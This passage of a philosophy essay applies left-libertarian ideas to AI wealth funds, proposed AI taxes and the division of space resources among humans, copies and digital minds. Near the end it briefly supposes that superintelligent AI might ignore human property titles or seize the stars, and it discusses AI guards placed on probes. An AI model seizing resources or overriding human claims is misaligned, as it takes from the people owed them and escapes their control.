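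The obvious objection is that nobody has a right to keep the market price of her labour from falling. A translator who loses her clients to an AI system can still translate, and self-ownership never gave her a right to clients, just as it gave scribes no right to customers after the invention of printing. Many English commoners, by contrast, had legal rights to graze animals on the land that Parliament enclosed. Vipra acknowledges this difference and calls what workers lose *de facto* rights.

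The analogy also conflicts with self-ownership. Paine could say that land belonged to everyone because no one had made it. Vipra calls intellectual capacity the common property of humanity because societies produce it. But people who fully own themselves own their ability to think. If that ability belonged to humanity, a surgeon would owe rent for using her own brain. Vipra draws on Marx's idea of a "general intellect" and does not need to accept full self-ownership, whereas left-libertarians do, so they cannot use this part of the argument.

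Vipra has a better defence in another principle of Paine's, that civilization should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began. This principle concerns how people end up and holds regardless of who owns anybody's intellect. The translator also has an ordinary left-libertarian claim, because she cannot live off land that other people hold. That mattered less while she could earn a wage. Vallentyne would also give her a larger share of the fund if automation had left her worse off. Automation therefore makes the fund more urgent and may change how it should be divided, but it does not increase the 5 to 40.

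### Models that build themselves

Jay Chaudhary, a fellow at the organisation Capita, argues in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) that the public should get a dividend from AI wealth, as residents of Alaska and Alberta do from oil and gas. A defender of the companies can say that engineers made the models and sold their labour for wages, and that investors own what they paid for. Chaudhary replies that this will soon stop being true, because he expects most of the wealth to come from later models that write their own successors. If machines create wealth in ways that people neither direct nor understand, he argues, no person or company can justly claim all of it. He sets aside the separate argument that taxpayers deserve a return on publicly funded research.

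Taken literally, Chaudhary's point would make AI wealth a natural resource. But something no person made can still have an owner, as a calf belongs to the farmer who owns the cow. For Tideman and Vallentyne, someone who has paid the rent on the natural resources she used owns the product, however little of the work she did herself. A self-improving model runs on chips that the company bought and was developed from a model that its engineers wrote. Chaudhary therefore needs the further premise that people deserve only wealth they had an active part in creating. Many people find that premise attractive, but it would count against nearly all income from capital, including the rent on a house built forty years ago.

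### The disputed 35

Profit above the normal return may come partly from patents or copyrights. Left-libertarians can object to these directly, since a patent stops other people from using their own hands and machines in certain ways. The natural remedy is to abolish the patent, which would lower prices for the company's customers but leave no money for a fund. Another part of the profit may come from being one of very few sellers. Growiec and colleagues point out that the cost of training a leading model leaves the world market to a handful of companies. Yet the customers pay willingly, and the theory has no rule against having few competitors. Taxing the advantage would mean treating it as Van Parijs treats scarce jobs.

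Korinek and Lockwood can justify taxing it without any theory of ownership. They count any return above the normal one as economic rent, which a government can in principle take without changing what anyone does. A company that would have gone ahead for revenue of 65 will still go ahead if the state takes the other 35. On this reasoning, the 35 and the 5 are equally good things to tax, and the rate on both could approach 100 per cent. This efficiency argument gives nobody an ownership claim, unlike Henry George's argument about who owns the land. The two are easy to confuse because economists call both amounts "rent" and cite George for the principle.

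The two approaches can also imply different policies on land itself. Korinek and Lockwood show that where a government cannot raise consumption taxes any further, the best tax on a fixed factor satisfies Cov(*u′(c)*, *f*) = 0, where *u′(c)* is how much a person would gain from a little more consumption and *f* is how much of the factor she owns. For land, this means the tax should rise until people who own more land no longer tend to gain less from extra consumption. If landowners were no richer than other people, the condition would hold without any tax, but Steiner's fund would still collect the full rent.

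Some of the 35 may not be rent in the economists' sense either. Suppose investors back two companies before anyone knows which will succeed, and each needs revenue of 65 to cover its costs, including the normal return. One takes in 100 and the other 40. The first has 35 to spare and the second is 25 short, so the average gain is 5 per company. If the state took the 35 from the first and gave the second nothing, the investors would be 25 short overall and would probably not back the next pair. Korinek and Lockwood say that a proper tax on rents would have to treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult in practice.

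Vincent (2026), in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity*, would tax the part of the profit that comes from what he calls the data commons, which includes Wikipedia, open-source code, public posts and click data. The state would presume that a set share of the rent from a powerful model came from this source, with 50 per cent as a placeholder. A company could lower its bill by documenting where its data came from and testing which data produced which abilities. In his example, a system earns $10 billion in rents, of which $5 billion is presumed taxable. If the company shows that half the relevant data was licensed or otherwise fairly obtained, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion, and with fully licensed data it would be close to zero. For our company, 17.5 of its 35 would be taxable at first.

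The 50 per cent figure is hard to defend as a measure of what the data contributed. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, argue that the public should co-own AI companies because the models would be worthless without the public's data. But the models would also be worthless without chips or electricity. If everyone who supplied something indispensable could claim the full value, the claims would add up to several times the revenue.

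Vincent's plan makes more sense as a substitute for payments that companies should have made to individuals. Under it, a company that has paid the people who made its data owes almost nothing, as one would expect if the debt was to those people. Where millions of people are each owed a few cents, paying into a public fund may be the only practical way to settle. This is the best answer to the objection that authors' claims are individual, and a left-libertarian could accept it if authors own their words. But it doesn't apply to people who knowingly gave their work away, and the fund still pays those who contributed nothing.

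### The proposals of 2026

The largest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of their stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. It is less certain that the fund would have the cash, because the bill bars payments that would require it to sell shares, and young AI companies may have no profits to distribute. Anthropic, which went public in November, will probably burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market,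 according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

The bill's findings give two reasons for public ownership. One is that AI is a "public resource" whose value comes from humanity's collective intelligence. The other is that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and other people. These reasons do not fit together well, because the work can only have been stolen from those people if it belonged to them, and then they, rather than the public, have the claim to compensation. Neither reason explains why the tax should also fall on companies that make AI chips or advanced robots, which may never have trained a model on anyone's work. As with Alaska's oil, a resource that belongs to humanity would call for a worldwide dividend, which here would be about $43 per person.

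By taking half the stock, the fund would also take half the normal return. If our company paid out everything it owed its shareholders, the fund would receive 27.5, with 17.5 coming from the disputed profit and 10 from the return that investors required. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued new shares, so future investors would face the same loss. Korinek and Lockwood think public stakes in AI companies can capture gains without discouraging investment, but they describe governments turning tax revenue into stakes, which is different from taking half of each new issue. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries behind the funds of Norway and Alaska. A left-libertarian would add that those governments at least started with oil that nobody had made. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies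 Unveiled by Sanders*, considered the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans.

AI companies have made their own proposals, usually for reasons that concern the future more than past debts. OpenAI has called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", a phrase the Sanders bill quotes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested universal capital accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that the main difficulty will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", since growth itself will need little encouragement. His argument rests on expected inequality, so it would apply equally if the companies had made everything themselves. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and President Trump came to favour a voluntary arrangement over a tax. They object to this arrangement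 because the companies would negotiate the terms in private and this or a later administration could cancel them.

In October, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 per cent of its shares. The board could add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a base, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Three days after the announcement, the plan still needed stockholders' approval, and the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as a new entity within the company. Members of the public would therefore have no shares of their own and no right to a payment, so the fund is closer to a charitable foundation than to a citizen dividend.

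The idea of promising such gifts in advance goes back at least to the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. A company that signed it would commit to giving away part of any profits above a threshold so high that no company had yet reached it. Korinek and Lockwood class such clauses as voluntary commitments. A company that never signs one owes nothing under it, whereas under Steiner's theory a landowner owes the fund whether or not she ever agreed to. Because the obligation comes from a contract, even Nozick could not object to enforcing it. But the company may promise any part of the 35 it likes, which will not satisfy someone who thinks the public already owns that money.

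## Equal shares of the resources of space

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Because the universe is expanding, most of the galaxies that astronomers can see are already too far away for even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light to reach. *If the stars were given out today* puts the number of galaxies still within reach at 20 billion, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe*.

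Until recently, nobody had a practical reason to ask who owns the resources of space. Some writers now expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, to design self-copying probes and the industry to launch them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making early arrangements temporary. It also warns that a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system and make its lead permanent. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) describes two ways the leader could do this. It could occupy scarce sites that have no good substitute, which would make entry more expensive for everyone else, or it could stop rivals' launches by force.

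Left-libertarian premises fit the resources of space better than they fit AI companies, whose income comes mostly from things people made. Nobody made the stars, and almost nobody has taken any, so a common claim would not deprive anyone of something they bought in good faith. On the equal-share view, each of 8 billion people could take 2.5 average galaxies without paying and would owe the others for anything beyond that. Narveson could repeat that human activity creates all the value, since a star is useless until someone builds a probe. But an explorer who pays competitive rent still keeps whatever her work was worth. If a star system will yield 100, and reaching and developing it costs 90 including a normal return, bidders will offer only 10 for the site. By the same measure, most galaxies have no rent today, so the claim, though strong in principle, may be worth very little for a long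 time.

### "The province of all humans"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, bans "national appropriation" of space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. It lets every state use space freely and requires that this use benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. The treaty does not assign shares to anyone or settle whether a company may keep the ore it digs up. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract. Salter (2026) suggests in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with international law than public ones.

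The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to common ownership. It treats the Moon as the common heritage of mankind. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that the agreement calls for an international regime to manage lunar resources and share them among all countries. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A left-libertarian would also want the shares to go to individuals rather than to countries. If every country received the same amount, the share per citizen would be more than 100,000 times as large in Tuvalu as in India.

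On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that all of outer space is "the province of all humans" and open to permanent settlement by Americans. But Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith (*Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, 2026) that the phrase does not make space a global commons in law, and that several administrations have held this position. On that reading, anyone may go to space without owing anything to those who stay behind, which is much closer to Nozick's view than to Steiner's.

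### Galaxies for everyone in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for dividing space is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and presents mainly as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan for space appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they feared that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

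Under the plan, everyone receives claims to space resources, which they can trade for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses making people wait before they sell, and also releasing the resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The epilogue describes another scheme that gives 10 per cent to people who behaved altruistically. Superintelligent guards on every probe might enforce the claims.

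Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach. Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or four of its 20 billion galaxies. A thousand years' delay would lose 4,000 galaxies, or 0.00002 per cent of the total.

Equal claims resemble Steiner's equal shares, but the supplement gives a reason for them that does not depend on who made the stars. If people expect bargaining power to settle the division, they will compete for power as superintelligence arrives instead of cooperating to make it safe. This is a good reason to agree on some division early, but it would support an unequal division just as well if the powerful were more likely to accept it. The reserve for altruists is harder to reconcile with left-libertarianism, which does not make a person's claim to unowned resources depend on good behaviour.

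### Whether people may sell their shares

The epilogue concedes that the wealthy could gain control of much of space by buying other people's claims. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubts this. The commenter argues that each person would hold about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, and that there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

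Whether a few rich people could buy half of humanity's shares depends on the price. The world's assets are worth very roughly $500 trillion. If 20 billion galaxies were worth the same in total, each would cost $25,000, and one person's share of 2.5 galaxies would cost $62,500. Half of humanity's shares would then cost $250 trillion, which no group of billionaires has. But few people today would pay much for a galaxy that no probe can reach for a billion years. At $250 a galaxy, half of humanity's shares would cost $2.5 trillion, which a few rich families could pay together.

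Such a sale could create inequality that matters more than the ordinary kind. People soon get little benefit from extra houses, but if minds run on computers, the energy a person controls may determine how long she can live. Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander discusses the prospect of a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmic endowment forever. Steiner's fund would not collect their estates, because they would never die.

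One remedy is to ban selling shares, borrowing against them, or leasing them for very long periods. Supporters can cite Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few owners soon gained control. The law already bans some sales to protect the seller, such as those of organs and pension rights.

But full ownership includes the right to transfer what one owns. This is a particular problem for Steiner, who thinks the holder of a right can waive it. If a woman may not give up her galaxy, then on his theory the real right belongs to whoever can enforce that ban. Vallentyne lets people sell themselves into slavery, so he could hardly stop them from selling a star. A left-libertarian can answer that people fully own themselves, but that their rights over natural resources may come with conditions from the start. Tideman has an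 even better answer. If the owner of a share is a person at one stage of life, she may sell this century's use of a galaxy but not the use that belongs to the person she will be in a million years.

Another remedy is to hold most of space back. An authority could allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later, through a new competition or civic process. The first sphere holds very roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people. Later rounds would let people correct earlier mistakes and give another chance to a family that sold everything in the first round. But the winners of the first round would enter the second with more energy and better minds, so a competition would need handicaps. Equal shares in each round would avoid that problem, but would require deciding who counts as a claimant.

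### Rent instead of title

Henry George's approach would leave the shares tradable and remove most of the reason to hoard them. If a site yields a rent *R* each year, the holder pays an annual charge *T*, and the interest rate is *r*, a buyer will pay about (*R* − *T*)/*r* for it. With *R* at 10, *r* at 5 per cent and no charge, the site costs 200. If the charge takes the full rent, the price falls to zero. Someone who made a fortune before superintelligence could not then buy a star outright. To hold one, she would have to match the best bid every year, and everyone else would share what she paid.

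This could work for the Moon and the asteroids. It could not work the same way between galaxies. Light takes 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so sending a bill from Earth and getting a reply would take five million years. Settlers near the edge of the reachable universe could never send anything back, because the expansion of the universe would carry them out of range. An authority could collect the whole rent in advance by auctioning galaxies and dividing the proceeds, but then it would be selling permanent titles again, at prices set only by people alive at the time. The alternative is to collect rent in each galaxy and pay it to whoever lives there. People on Earth would then get none of the rent from other galaxies, and equality between galaxies would depend on how they were first divided.

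### Copies and later generations

An equal share is 2.5 galaxies only if the number of claimants stays at 8 billion. Suppose one person has her mind copied onto a computer and makes 8 billion copies, each of whom counts as a person. There are now about 16 billion claimants, so each share halves to 1.25 galaxies, but she and her copies together hold 10 billion galaxies. Releasing resources in stages makes this worse, since anyone who expects another round in a century has until then to multiply.

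Counting all the copies as one claimant would remove the incentive. But copies who live apart soon have different memories and plans, and a theory that gives every person full self-ownership cannot easily treat 8 billion of them as one. A rule that fits the theory better would make the original provide for her copies from her own share. At 200 billion stars to a galaxy, her 2.5 galaxies would give her and each copy about 60 stars. None of them would be poor, but on Vallentyne's view strangers would still have to give something up, because each copy would have far less than a stranger's 2.5 galaxies and never chose to exist.

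The remaining option is to limit copying itself. Copying a mind takes chips and energy, so an authority could avoid the apparent conflict with self-ownership by attaching the limit to the use of those natural resources. The same reasoning allowed a charge for standing on the island, and it faces the same objection that self-ownership then protects very little.

Ordinary descendants raise the problem more slowly. Steiner and Vallentyne, in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009), trace it to the nature of rights. If a right protects its holder's choices, as Steiner thinks, people who do not yet exist have no rights against anyone now, just as the dead have none. The present generation could then divide all 20 billion galaxies among its own members without wronging anyone born later. If rights protect interests, future people may have claims that depend on their coming to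 exist. But dividing a fixed stock equally among all of them requires knowing how many there will be. A thousand generations of 8 billion people would get a four-hundredth of a galaxy each, and if the number of people has no limit, no share above zero is small enough for everyone to get one.

In *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003), Otsuka avoids the headcount by requiring each generation to leave resources at least as valuable as those it took. A generation that collects light from a star that would have shone into empty space has used up nothing, but one that dismantles the star for fuel must leave something of equal worth. The rule also counts against permanent private titles to galaxies, even if everyone alive gets the same number, since later people would find nothing left to claim. It protects later people less well if their numbers grow, because a stock that keeps its value while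 the population doubles gives each person half as much. Otsuka's rule therefore needs either a per-person standard or some limit on population growth.

### Digital minds as self-owners

Most future claimants might be digital, either copies of human brains or AI systems built from scratch, and Steiner's theory treats the two differently. Steiner argues that parents do not own their children because children derive partly from inherited genetic information. A copied human brain also derives partly from that information. An AI system does not, and its makers wrote the code and bought the chips, so Steiner's reasoning seems to imply that they own it however intelligent it becomes. That is a good reason to prefer Vallentyne's account, on which agents who can direct their own lives own themselves. If an AI system is such an agent, its maker may not own it, and running it for profit without its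 consent is forced labour.

*Personhood for digital minds is good* (Harsimony, 2026) reaches part of this conclusion without any claim about moral status. It argues that digital minds should own their labour and have the right to trade, because more traders and better incentives make everyone richer, and it postpones the question of votes. Corporations already have rights like these, but nobody thinks a corporation is owed an equal share of the resources of space. The argument therefore cannot support a digital mind's claim to one.

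Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), raise the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Maximizing total well-being would mean giving them nearly everything. Equal shares would give each of them as much as a human, and the equal-opportunity view would give them less, because they need less to live equally well. Left-libertarianism therefore protects humans from losing their resources to minds that make better use of them, but it doesn't stop each human's share from shrinking if there are many digital minds. With a hundred digital self-owners for every human, an equal share falls from 2.5 galaxies to about a fortieth of one. That is still five billion stars, so a human could bear the loss far more easily than a digital mind could bear having nothing.

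### Whether the claims would last

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that people who expect to trade AI shares for galaxies lack imagination about the future. Property rights depend on someone able and willing to enforce them, and superintelligent AI might have no reason to respect a human's title. *Dos Capital* lists other assumptions behind the idea of humans owning galaxies, namely that people will remain the main holders of capital, that they will keep investing sensibly among minds that outmatch them, and that private claims will stand forever at any scale.

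A left-libertarian can rightly reply that the theory concerns what people are owed, and that an AI system that seized the stars would wrong them just as a human conqueror would. But this doesn't help someone decide whether to bargain for a share. The practical reply is to build in enforcement before any probe leaves. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement. News of a conquest could take millions of years to reach the neighbours, so each probe would carry an AI guard that maintains overwhelming power in its colony, stops settlers from seizing what belongs to others, and lets probes leave only if they carry a copy of it. The guard might also collect taxes, which could include local rent.

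The guards would need to watch large factories and audit computing, and a flaw shared by every copy would endanger every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. The guards would also lock in whatever division they were built to protect, so a mistake about who counts as a claimant could last as long as the guards do.

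Where enforcement is weaker, the way shares are divided affects how long the claims survive. If a few families had bought most of the galaxies at $250 each, whoever held power a thousand years later would have an obvious reason to cancel the sales, and many people would support them. Equal shares would give nearly everyone a claim to defend, but that would help only while the claimants, human or digital, had the power to defend it.
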